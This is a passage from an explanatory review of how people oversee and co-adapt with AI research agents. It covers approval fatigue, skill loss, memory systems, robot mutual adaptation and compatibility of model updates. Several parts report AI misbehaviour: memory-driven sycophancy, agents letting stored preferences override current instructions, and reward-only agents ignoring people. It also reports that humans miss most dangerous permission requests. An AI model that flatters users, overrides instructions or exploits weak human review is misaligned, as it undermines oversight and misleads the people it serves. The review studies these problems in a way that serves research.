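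If 97% of requests are safe, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Their response to a dangerous request is better evidence, and the August post reports a test of this. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

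Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue would produce this drop, but people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers worked in a specially built environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to justify making an automated check the default. Even so, a failure rate of more than 86% is too high to dismiss, and it suggests that reviewing every action protects much less than it appears to.

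The same users are far more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often than permission requests, describe the work at a level people can judge, and usually include something to disagree about. A team with limited attention would therefore do better to focus on an agent's plans than on hundreds of individual commands.

### Learning with an AI assistant

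People also need enough understanding to recognise a bad plan. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers acquire that understanding when an AI assistant helps them with unfamiliar work. The 52 participants used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. Half could use a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write complete solutions. The others had the same instructions and web search but no AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

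InfoQ (2026) reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect. The AI group was about two minutes faster, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The typical participant ran into three errors during the tasks without AI and one with it. Shen and Tamkin think that people learned by fixing errors, which would mean that the assistant removed some of the most useful practice.

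Participants used the assistant in quite different ways. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
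| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people who scored well had asked for explanations or worked out the errors themselves. Those who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix their code scored worst and were the slowest.

These groups are very small, and participants chose how to use the assistant. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out, the experiment shows that access to AI lowered the average score, but its comparison between patterns is only descriptive. Programmers who learn quickly may also be more likely to ask about concepts.

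In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke raises other objections. About half of the AI group retyped some or all of the assistant's code instead of pasting it, which hid a 25% gain in speed among the rest. GPT-4o was also already an old model. More importantly, people who learn less from each task may make up for it by completing more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much per task would need to complete a third more tasks to learn as much overall. That only works if later tasks teach what the earlier ones didn't, and Goedecke suspects that nothing really replaces working through the code by hand.

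Results from other experiments differ on whether AI harms learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a learning session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by about a quarter. A week later, students who had been given AI still had an advantage, though a smaller one. Some of them may have broken the rules on the first test, but the effect was still positive after excluding those who admitted it or were caught by supervisors.

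Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews these and other studies and finds effects on unaided skill that range from clearly negative to clearly positive. The difference may be explained by how much of the thinking people leave to the AI, but Fan considers this unproven because no study assigned that amount at random. In trials with 1,222 participants, for example, AI assistance harmed later unaided work mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints, but participants had chosen what to ask for. Fan also distinguishes between using a skill and acquiring one. A data scientist who has tuned fraud detectors for ten years risks little by delegating the next one, but may learn little about an unfamiliar method by having an agent apply it, even though they have to judge the results.

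People who use AI may not notice gaps in their own knowledge. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask AI for help in the second. They did better with AI than they did afterwards without it. Those who had asked for help went on to solve 3.42 items correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People who struggled may have been more likely to ask for help, so the AI may not have caused the whole difference.

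### Practice, hints and feedback

The oldest remedy is practice without automation. Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Operators at one plant switched to manual control on their own initiative during the night shift, unless a manager was present. Casner's team likewise recommended more practice in flight or on a simulator, and some airlines encourage pilots to switch off the autopilot from time to time, as Inside Science reports.

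This remedy is plausible, but the pilot studies, which show that unused skills can weaken, don't establish that a given amount of practice restores them. Making people decide everything alongside the computer can also backfire. In one study that Bainbridge cites, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's.

Changing what the AI provides has stronger experimental support. Fan describes a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students with a version that gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better on practice problems, with no detectable harm on the exam.

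People can also do the work themselves and let the AI comment on it. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues with 968 participants, people practised communicating with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them, and their skill improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. The feedback probably has to be specific. Alsaiari and colleagues followed 329 students for a semester and found that those who received direct suggestions had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who received only questions for reflection. Combining suggestions and questions worked better than either alone.

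These trials involved students and conversation skills, so they don't show how much a research agent's user would gain, but the methods would be easy to adapt. A data scientist could tune a small model by hand once a month and have the agent criticise the choices afterwards. They could also take a minute to write down what they expect from a run before opening its log. Comparing the prediction with the result provides the kind of feedback that Bainbridge considered essential for building knowledge of a process.

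Teams need more deliberate practice as a system becomes more reliable. Correcting an agent several times a day gives a team practice as part of its normal work, but if the agent fails only twice a year, the team has to set aside time to practise. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training people. That expense is hard to justify to a manager who bought the system to save staff time.

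## How systems adapt to their users

Software can also change to suit its users. An adaptive system makes such changes itself, while an adaptable one lets the user make them. For example, a data scientist might pin a chart of model speeds to the top of an AutoML control panel, or the panel might detect that they open the chart often and move it there. The adaptive panel saves effort but changes the layout without the user asking.

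### Menus that rearrange themselves

Findlater and McGrenere (2004), in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, gave 27 students three versions of a menu with a top section for four quick-access items. In the static version, these items never changed. In the adaptive version, the software filled the section with frequently and recently used items, and could change it after every selection. In the adaptable version, the section started empty and students filled it by clicking arrows. Each student made the same 200 selections twice with each menu, and could customise the adaptable one in between. The second rounds went as follows:

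| Menu | Average time, all 27 students | Average time, the 22 who customised properly | Students who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 307 seconds | 302 seconds | 4 |
| Adaptable | 319 seconds | 301 seconds | 15 |
| Adaptive | 332 seconds | 327 seconds | 8 |

The static menu had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers knew which selections were coming and put the best four items at the top. The adaptable menu beat the adaptive one except among students who used the adaptable menu first. Four of the five students who didn't customise properly were in that group. Students in that group had not yet seen a menu with useful items at the top, so they may not have realised why they should make one.

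The times also exclude customising, which took 142 seconds on average. Students who customised were 26 seconds faster per 200 selections with the adaptable menu than with the adaptive one, so they would need about 1,100 selections to make up that time. The office assistant whose logs supplied the selections made only 788 from these menus in 20 weeks. Speed is therefore a weak reason to prefer the adaptable menu. Control and consistency seem to have mattered more, since 15 students found the adaptive menu the most frustrating and only one chose the adaptable menu.

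The way the menu adapted may have been the problem. In *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (2006), Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues compared three adaptive versions of Microsoft Word's toolbars with the ordinary one. The first copied useful buttons to an extra toolbar, the second moved them from menus to the main toolbar, and the third coloured them magenta. In a test with 26 people on realistic documents, the version that copied buttons ranked highest. In a second test, eight researchers clicked a series of buttons as instructed. They were significantly faster with copied buttons than with the ordinary toolbar, but only marginally faster with moved ones.

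Moving buttons shifted everything around them, although it should have saved more clicks than copying because it promoted only the buttons that were hard to reach. When the system copied buttons to an extra toolbar instead, people who ignored the toolbar still found every button in its usual place. Gajos and colleagues suspect that the pace of change matters too. An earlier menu that adapted once per session had done well, whereas Findlater and McGrenere's could change after every click.

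Both explanations suggest that users need to be able to predict an adaptive system. *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (Gajos, Everitt and colleagues, 2008) describes a later experiment with 23 people that complicates this. The extra toolbar either showed the eight most recently used buttons, a rule that most people worked out, or changed at random. The researchers also set it to contain the right button either 50% or 70% of the time. Predictability and accuracy both made people feel more in control, but only accuracy made them faster, cutting the average time from 197 to 177 seconds.

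Predictability probably matters more in a research agent than it did in Word. A toolbar's wrong guess delays the user only for a moment, but a research agent that guesses wrongly what its user wants could waste a night of computing, and the user might not find out until morning.

### What an agent can learn from its user

Word's toolbars could learn only from clicks. A research agent can also learn from edits, comments and answers to questions. The data scientist's behaviour might affect it like this:

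| What the data scientist does | What the agent might infer | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects several slow models | They want fast models | The limits of its search |
| Rewrites a plan so that label checks come first | They want to check data before training | The order of later plans |
| Approves 20 requests in a row | They don't need to see such requests | When it pauses |
| Says they distrust results they can't explain | They value explanations over small gains | Which experiments it proposes |

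*Personalized Auto Research* argues that this kind of learning is essential, because without it researchers who set the same goal get much the same research. *NanoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that stores what it learns as reusable skills, as memories, and as changes to the parameters of the model that plans its work. The parameter changes are for feedback that is hard to write down as a rule, such as a general preference for simpler methods. The system did better than existing ones on 20 research topics, according to both simulated and human researchers.

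Approvals are the least reliable signal in the table, because people also approve requests when they are in a hurry. Suppose a user would agree with 80% of an agent's requests but reads only one in ten and approves the rest unread. The approval rate would be 98%. SmartPause, which adjusts its threshold for pausing based on past approvals, would then learn to pause less often for this user. An agent could avoid this mistake by learning mainly from edits, rejections and comments, which take some thought. It could ignore approvals that arrive faster than anyone could have read the request, and it should never count a missing reply as agreement.

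An agent may store a preference correctly and still not follow it. In tests reported in *Leto* (2026), an agent using the Leto memory system followed the preferences it had detected 64% of the time, compared with 32% to 56% under other memory systems. When given the full conversation history instead of a memory system, the agent followed the stated preference in only 3.3% of cases.

Preferences about how to work together seem especially easy to lose. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found that memory systems which search past conversations retrieve what the user worked on but rarely how they wanted to be consulted. Three such systems chose the user's preferred way of interacting only about half the time, no better than an agent without memory. Only memory kept in a file clearly helped. A data scientist who has told an agent not to interrupt for crashed runs would be wise to put that instruction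 in the research brief as well.

### Lessons that fade

AutoResearchClaw, the 23-stage research system that includes SmartPause, also keeps lessons from one run to the next. Liu and colleagues designed it to extract them from repaired errors, changes of direction, human feedback and checks of the finished paper. Each lesson has a category, a recommended remedy and a severity between 0 and 1. When a new run begins, the system retrieves relevant lessons, ranks them by weight and adds them to the agents' instructions in plain language. The weight halves every 30 days by default:

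weight = severity × 0.5^(days since the lesson ÷ 30)

A lesson with a severity of 0.8 has a weight of 0.4 after 30 days and 0.2 after 60, when a new lesson with a severity of 0.3 ranks above it. All lessons fade at the same rate, so two old lessons never change places. Old lessons lose rank only when newer ones overtake them, which will happen faster in a busy team's system than in a quiet one's.

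Fading makes sense for a lesson about a software fault that an update will probably fix, but much less for a rule such as "never train on the test data", which stays valid. Lessons about rare events can also fade before they are needed. Suppose an agent learns in January that the bank's fraud detector mistakes Christmas shopping for fraud. If the lesson starts with a severity of 0.8, its weight is about 0.0004 when it next matters, 11 months later.

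The formula uses severity to set a lesson's starting weight, but severity doesn't determine how long the lesson stays true. A better store might keep rules until someone withdraws them, keep facts about a dataset until the dataset changes, and let only the other lessons fade. Restarting the decay whenever a mistake recurs would not be enough, because a lesson that works prevents the mistake and would therefore fade for lack of new evidence until the mistake came back.

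Liu and colleagues tested the store by removing it. Across ten topics, average paper quality fell from 5.62 to 5.14 out of 10, and the number of topics with a finished paper fell from ten to nine. The differences are small and could be due to chance. The test also ran without human input, so it doesn't show whether lessons from human feedback help.

### A record of one researcher's taste

In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to show agents which questions their user finds worth asking, which agents can't learn from past failures. They used kkanbu, a record of one researcher's taste that agents can consult. The team was studying how simulated four-legged robots learn to cross a room full of obstacles, and an earlier loop in the style of autoresearch had drifted into small refinements of its best design.

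The record contains 54 statements joined by 79 links with labels such as "supports" and "challenges". Each statement has a reason and a level of confidence. The researcher supplied 12 of the statements directly. The other 42 came from interviews in which a language model looked for gaps in the record and asked about them. The researcher approved or edited each answer. One statement, with a confidence of 0.90, reads in part "a score I can't explain mechanistically isn't a real result to me". To protect the researcher's privacy, the interviews also produced a fictional life story that could explain the same values.

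When an agent asks a question, kkanbu searches its record for statements that share the question's keywords, adds others up to two links away, and has a language model answer in the researcher's voice. Agents consulted it when they chose what to look for in the literature, designed an experiment, decided what to examine in the results, and picked the next open question. The team froze the record before the experiments began, so kkanbu learned nothing new about its user during the run.

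Zhang and colleagues ran the same loop with and without kkanbu in 11 lines of research. In both versions, agents had to write down a prediction before each experiment, along with the result that would disprove it, and could not change either afterwards. Scores are weighted success rates, with crowded rooms counting more:

| | With kkanbu | Without kkanbu |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Completed experiments that disproved their hypothesis | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
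| Best score from training | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Experiments that adapted the robot's behaviour after training | 5 | 0 |
| Best score with such an adaptation | 92.4 | Not tried |

Neither version drifted, so the rules about predictions were probably enough to prevent drift. kkanbu mostly changed where the agents searched. It proposed a filter that makes an already trained robot avoid collisions, which raised one robot's score from 87.5 to 92.4. The team picked the best of five filter settings using the same test that produced the score, so the gain may be somewhat inflated. kkanbu also caused the failures that used the most resources, and its hypotheses were right no more often than those of the agents working without it.

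The version with kkanbu was better at sharing findings between lines of research. Without kkanbu, the system discovered separately in about seven lines that the expert it was imitating never sidestepped an obstacle, and only then acted on this in one of them. With kkanbu, a failure in one line informed another within a day. A shared log of results might have provided the same benefit without any record of taste.

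The comparison has other weaknesses. Different researchers ran the versions on separate computers, which could explain some of the differences. The loop's rules already reflected much of the researcher's taste, so kkanbu had less to add. The paper is also inconsistent about the version without kkanbu. According to the main text, the agents had no record of taste, but an appendix mentions a fixed summary taken from the same record.

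### In charge or replaced

The PyPI page for *kkanbu*, apparently the same tool, describes it as an oracle that "proxies for the user". This could keep a researcher in charge of far more work than they could supervise directly. The agents can draw on the researcher's reasons in every experiment, including those that start overnight, and can ask about choices the research brief did not cover.

However, a language model makes those choices for the researcher by extrapolating from 54 statements. The experiment measured how the research turned out, not whether kkanbu chose what the researcher would have chosen. A simple test would be to have the researcher answer 30 of the agents' questions without seeing kkanbu's answers. If 27 matched, it would be reasonable to delegate routine choices, but if only 15 matched, the agents would often be acting on choices the researcher wouldn't have made.

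Because its record was frozen, kkanbu also could not revise the researcher's ideas of what is interesting after surprising results, as a good researcher would. The researcher therefore stays in charge only if they regularly review kkanbu's decisions, overrule the bad ones and update the record. They could start with the nine responses in the run that kkanbu marked as uncertain, which were four refusals to answer and five answers with a warning attached. It would make sense to send all such questions to the researcher.

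### Learning the user's mistakes

A system that learns a user's preferences can also learn the user's false beliefs. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested language models on artificial conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. Models with memory systems went along with the misconception more than models given the earlier conversations themselves. Much of the harm came from the step that extracts memories from a conversation, perhaps because a short summary keeps the belief and drops the doubts around it.

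Knowing a user can also make a system too agreeable. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that a memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable answers to requests for personal advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so the problem seems avoidable. In research, an agent that knows the data scientist likes decision trees might report that a decision tree beat another model when the two performed equally well.

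One remedy is to store preferences and factual claims separately. "I prefer simple models" is an instruction, which data can't prove wrong. But the agent should test a claim like "Payments at night are mostly fraud" and give it less weight as evidence comes in, as πBO does with a user's prior. *PersistBench* (2026) counts it as a failure if stored beliefs sway the response to a question that calls for a neutral, factual answer. A team could apply this standard by letting the agent use its memory to choose experiments and having a second agent without that memory judge the results.

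A system can adapt to its user without flattering them. When kkanbu's agents confirmed a hypothesis for the first time, kkanbu was as critical of the success as it was of failures, and designed a test that exposed a weakness in a method it had favoured. The researcher's record showed that they valued explanations over scores, so acting on their taste meant being sceptical. A record of someone who mainly likes good news might make the system less sceptical.

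### Visible reasons, editing and resets

An agent that has learned a lot about its user can become harder to predict. *Why Bother Me Again?* found that agents carry preferences from one context into another. A system may also put its inferences from the past above the user's current instruction, a conflict examined in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026). For example, an agent that has learned to avoid neural networks might leave them out even when the data scientist asks it to try everything. According to a summary of *PrefDisco*, 29% of simple attempts to personalise matched users' preferences worse than a generic answer did.

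Current instructions should therefore override stored preferences, and the agent should point out when the two conflict and explain any change in its behaviour. *STARK* (2026) includes sample memory entries that list the evidence for each preference. One entry records a preference for a certain training method, based on one rejected paper and one accepted paper. Another records a rule about how thoroughly to test a system's parts, learned from a single rejection. Both have a confidence of 0.62. A researcher who sees these can object that one rejection is weak evidence, or that the reviewers had complained about something else.

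The researcher then needs a way to correct the entry. Emami and colleagues describe Denario, a research system that keeps its working memory in plain text files, which scientists can edit before the system continues. Preferences stored in a model's parameters, as in part of NanoResearch, are much harder to inspect or correct one at a time. A team that stores preferences this way should save a copy of the model before each update.

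Clearing everything a system has learned about its user is a last resort. Microsoft Office 2000 let users reset what its adaptive menus had learned, but not view or edit it. That is acceptable for a menu, which can relearn someone's habits in a few days. Clearing a research agent's memory could delete a year of useful lessons along with one false one. It would be better to let users delete a single entry, ignore the memory for one run, or restore a version saved before the error appeared.

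With these controls, someone must also decide who holds the record. *Personal Intelligence* (2026) proposes that users govern the record of their preferences and can take it from one system to another. Employers may object, because a record built at work can contain confidential details about data and projects. But if the bank kept the record, its agents could keep acting on the data scientist's preferences after that person had left and could no longer correct them.

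## Designing for adaptation on both sides

Users and systems often change at the same time. For example, a data scientist who gets too many questions from an agent might start writing longer research briefs to prevent them, while the agent learns from the data scientist's curt replies to ask less. Either change alone might have solved the problem, but together they may lead the agent to stay silent about something important, and it would be hard to tell which change caused the silence.

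In co-adaptation, user and system both change in response to each other over repeated use. In *Users and Customizable Software*, Mackay (1990) defined co-adaptive phenomena as those in which the environment affects people's behaviour and their behaviour affects the environment. The idea comes from evolution, where plants and animals have both adapted to the atmosphere and changed its composition.

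### Email rules and customisation files

Mackay's *Responding to cognitive overload* gives the example of the Information Lens, a program that sorted email using rules its users wrote. The developers meant it to rank messages before anyone read them. Some users found a way to run the rules after reading their mail, which turned the program into an automatic filing system. The developers then redesigned it to support both uses with separate sets of rules. Users responded by writing "vacation rules", another unplanned use, which deleted messages aggressively after a week or more away.

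Each cycle depended on the developers noticing users' new habits and writing a new version. An agent with a memory can respond to a new habit by the next session, so users have much less time to get used to one version before the next arrives.

Mackay also studied the staff of Project Athena, a campus computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who were the first users of the X Window System. They could change its appearance and behaviour by editing customisation files. Of the 51 people who supplied full data, 43% had customised the software to restore its behaviour from before an update. The same share had automated something they noticed they were doing repeatedly. Lack of time had discouraged 63% from customising, and 33% had found the software too hard to modify.

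Staff were most likely to customise when they first joined, when they knew least about the system, and most made fewer changes as time went on. Newcomers often borrowed colleagues' files without checking how well they worked, and some of those files contained errors. A modern system that learned mainly from its users' first weeks could preserve a beginner's habits, or those of whichever colleague the beginner had copied. The staff worked at one unusually technical organisation decades ago, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere today, but users probably still try to undo software updates.

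### Goals that move

Gillies, Fiebrink and colleagues (2016) argue in *Human-Centered Machine Learning* that applying machine learning is co-adaptive. The person changes what the computer does, learns to use the tool better, and revises the goal in response to what the tool has learned. For example, someone training a program to recognise hand gestures may change how many gestures it should recognise, or switch to a different sensor, after seeing which gestures it confuses. Theory, by contrast, usually assumes that the user begins with a fixed concept for the model to match as closely as possible.

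Sun and colleagues make the same claim about AutoML. In their speech-recognition case, users of an app learned to say "7 to 9 AM", but the commercial service did not change in return, so the case shows adaptation on only one side. The Kenyan health organisation that began building its own system is a better example.

Recent work on language models describes similar changes. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) discusses "criteria drift", Shankar and colleagues' term for the way users' standards change as they see a model's outputs. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) adds that people sometimes rebuild their preferences after living with the consequences of an AI-supported decision. It recommends asking for their judgement when they decide and again after the consequences are visible.

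This makes it difficult to say whether a system has adapted well. Suppose a data scientist first asks for a fraud detector that catches as many frauds as possible, then sees how many honest customers the first model blocks and sets a limit on that number. The goal has improved, and a system that kept pursuing the original one would be getting worse. But if the data scientist stops asking for explanations because the agent never gives good ones, they have only lowered their expectations. In both cases, the user now accepts models they once rejected, and an agent that learns only from behaviour could not easily tell the cases apart without asking why.

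### A toy model of two moving targets

Simple arithmetic shows how two sensible corrections can combine badly. This is a toy model, not the result of an experiment. If the person corrects a fraction *a* of a mismatch and the system corrects a fraction *b* of it in the same round, then:

next mismatch = (1 − *a* − *b*) × current mismatch

Say the data scientist wants 12 questions a week and gets 22, a mismatch of 10. A negative mismatch means too few questions.

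| Person's correction (*a*) | System's correction (*b*) | Mismatch in successive rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 10, −10, 10, −10 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 10, −6, 3.6, −2.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 10, 2, 0.4, 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 |

When both sides correct the whole mismatch, the agent asks 22 questions one week and two the next, and keeps alternating indefinitely. The mismatch shrinks if *a* + *b* is between 0 and 2, and it does so without overshooting if the sum is no more than 1. Too high a learning rate causes the same oscillation, but nobody chooses *a* + *b* the way a practitioner chooses a learning rate.

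The model leaves out delay and changes in the user's goal. If the mismatch has been 10 for a while and the person always reacts one round late, corrections of 0.4 from each side take it from 10 to 2, then overshoot to −2.8 before it settles. If the number of questions the user wants drops by two every round, the mismatch settles at 2 ÷ (*a* + *b*) instead of disappearing. That is 2.5 when the two corrections add up to 0.8 and 10 when they add up to 0.2, so adapting very slowly isn't safe either.

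Real people ignore small problems, then lose patience and change several things at once, rather than correcting a constant fraction of each mismatch. They also differ from their systems in many ways, and fixing one mismatch can create another.

Most importantly, the mismatch measure doesn't capture whether the shared expectations of user and system are sound. If the data scientist stops asking for repeated runs and the agent stops doing them, the mismatch is zero, but both will mistake lucky results for improvements.

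### Robots that estimate how willing people are to change

The best experiments on mutual adaptation come from robotics. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), people used a joystick to direct a robot arm that cleared two bottles from a table. Each participant said which bottle they wanted to take first, and the researchers programmed the robot to treat the other as the better choice. This imitates a situation where the robot has information the person lacks, such as that one bottle is too heavy.

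To decide whether to insist on its own goal, the robot estimated the person's "adaptability", the probability that they would switch to the robot's goal after noticing a disagreement. The possible values were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose the robot starts by treating all five as equally likely, for an average of 0.5, and both sides' goals are obvious. If it moves towards its own bottle and the person keeps pushing the joystick the other way, the low values become more probable. By Bayes' rule, the average falls to 0.25 after one refusal and to about 0.17 after two.

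The robot weighed this estimate against the gain from the better bottle. That bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each move in open disagreement subtracted 0.32 points, so just over three such moves would cancel the gain. The robot soon accepted a stubborn person's choice but kept pursuing the better bottle with a flexible person.

The experiment compared three versions of the robot with 51 participants, each of whom did the task three times:

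| Version | What the robot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Always went to the better bottle | Best performance, by design, but lower trust than with mutual adaptation |
| One-way adaptation | Followed the person's preference | 15 of 17 people took the worse bottle every time |
| Mutual adaptation | Insisted or gave in, depending on its estimate | 9 of 16 people took the better bottle in the last round, and 12 of 16 did so at least once |

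Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 with mutual adaptation, significantly higher than with the robot that never gave in and not significantly different from trust in the robot that always did. With 16 or 17 people per group, the study could have missed a modest loss of trust. The researchers told participants in the two adaptive groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. The group whose robot never gave in did not get this warning, which may partly explain their lower trust.

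A more serious limit is that the robot was always right, because the researchers had decided which bottle was better. The results show that a robot with better information can often persuade people without annoying them, but a robot that was wrong would presumably have persuaded many of them too. An agent that proposes testing an unusual kind of model is seldom certain to be right, so its developers would need to make it insist less when its evidence is weak.

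The penalty for disagreement seems the most useful idea for research agents. In an earlier task, a person and a robot carried a table together, and the table didn't move if they turned it in opposite directions. Even a robot rewarded only for finishing therefore had to take the person into account. The robot arm could ignore the joystick, so Nikolaidis and colleagues had to add the penalty to stop it from doing so. A research agent with permission to launch its own experiments is more like the arm. If developers reward it only for a better score, it has no reason to give way to a person.

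*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) also describes cross-training, in which a person and a robot swap roles in a virtual rehearsal. By watching the person do its job, the robot learns how they would like it done. This made the teams work together more smoothly and increased trust. A data scientist could do something similar by choosing ten experiments while the agent predicts each choice, then predicting the agent's next ten.

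### How a robot should announce a change

*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) describes another experiment with the table-carrying task, which tested what the robot should say. The 151 participants, recruited online, chose their moves by clicking buttons and watched the result on video. Most preferred a direction that would leave the robot's sensors facing away from the door.

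When the robot showed its preference only by its movements, 60% of participants switched to the better direction. When it could also give an instruction such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", every participant switched, and trust remained about the same. When it could instead say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% switched, which was not significantly more than without speech, and the researchers couldn't show that trust had held up. Some participants doubted the claim, and one said "he thinks that he knows better than me". When the robot left out "I think", 90% switched, but this increase wasn't significant either, and people still seemed unconvinced.

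So a specific instruction worked better than a general claim to know best. Agents should still give reasons, because complete obedience is welcome only if the robot is right, and people already approve far too many dangerous requests from coding agents. The claim to know best may have failed because nobody could check it. Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast it with a driving study in which messages like "There is an obstacle ahead" improved people's driving. Drivers can check such a message by looking. An agent should therefore name the exact change it wants and give a reason the user can verify, such as the 12 mislabelled payments that led it to propose checking the labels first.

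### Updates that break what users have learned

The robots adapted within a few minutes of meeting someone, but a software update can change a system after its user has spent a year learning when to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, where the doctor still trusts it.

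Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both the old and new models get right ÷ cases that the old model gets right

Suppose the bank's old fraud detector classifies 800 of 1,000 payments correctly and its replacement classifies 850 correctly:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right (800)** | 700 | 100 |
| **Old model wrong (200)** | 150 | 50 |

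Compatibility is 700 ÷ 800, or 0.875. The new model fixes 150 old errors but makes 100 new ones in cases where users had learned to trust the system. The accuracy figures, 80% and 85%, don't show this. Some new errors do more harm than others. If the bank's staff always double-checked 60 of those 100 payments, only the other 40 would mislead them. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility for an individual user, counting only the cases where that person relies on the system.

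They tested the effect with an online game in which paid workers sorted objects into defective and not defective with the help of an AI called Marvin. The correct labels were random, so players couldn't learn the task, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong. Marvin might fail on every blue square, for instance. Players gained 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the computer work out the right answer, but they earned nothing when they did.

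After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Some players got a compatible update, which left Marvin with only a subset of its old errors, such as those on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which made Marvin fail on objects it had previously got right. Compatible updates improved the teams' results. With the incompatible update, teams did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because players had to learn its weaknesses again.

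The payments explain why the damage was so large. A player who knows exactly when the old Marvin fails accepts the other 80% of its answers and earns an average of 3.2 cents per round. If all of the new errors fall on objects that this player trusts, and the player doesn't change strategy, the average drops to 0.2 cents. A player who relearns the pattern perfectly earns 3.4 cents. The update adds only 0.2 cents per round for a player who fully adapts, but it costs a player who keeps the old strategy 3 cents per round.

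Players saw the result of every decision immediately, and their performance settled again within the remaining 75 rounds. Users of a research agent get slower and vaguer feedback. At five runs a week, 75 runs would take 15 weeks, and the next update might well arrive before then. But a team can tell its users what has changed, which should be much faster than letting them find out for themselves.

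Ordinary retraining doesn't protect users from such errors. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, using 200 examples for the old model and 5,000 for the new one. The new models were all better overall, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new model gets wrong 60 of every 100 cases the old model got right. Most real updates involve a smaller jump in data, so they may cause fewer of these errors.

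Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing the new model more heavily in training for errors on cases the old model got right. In the tests, a small extra penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility could require a real loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the penalty to each user, which improved the trade-off much more for some users than for others. Where the loss of accuracy would be too great, Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* says users will need a good explanation of how the model has changed.

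The score needs some adjustment for research agents because most of their tasks have no single correct answer. A team could keep 40 standard tasks with clear pass marks, such as reporting missing data or asking before changing the test set. Suppose the old agent passes 32 of them and the new one passes 36, including only 28 of the original 32. Compatibility is again 0.875, and the team should tell users about the four lost tasks. Because an agent's results vary between runs, the team should also run the old agent twice and calculate the same score between the two runs. If that score is only 0.9, most of the apparent loss is ordinary variation. The team would have to add tasks as users discover new things they care about, much as people in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* add test cases while they refine a prompt.

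### Two-way alignment

AI alignment usually means making an AI system act in accordance with human goals and values. Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, call this one-directional and propose bidirectional alignment, in which people and AI adapt to each other. They want people to be able to engage critically with AI as it changes. That aim is reasonable, but "bidirectional alignment" could also describe training people to behave in ways that suit the system, which is quite different.

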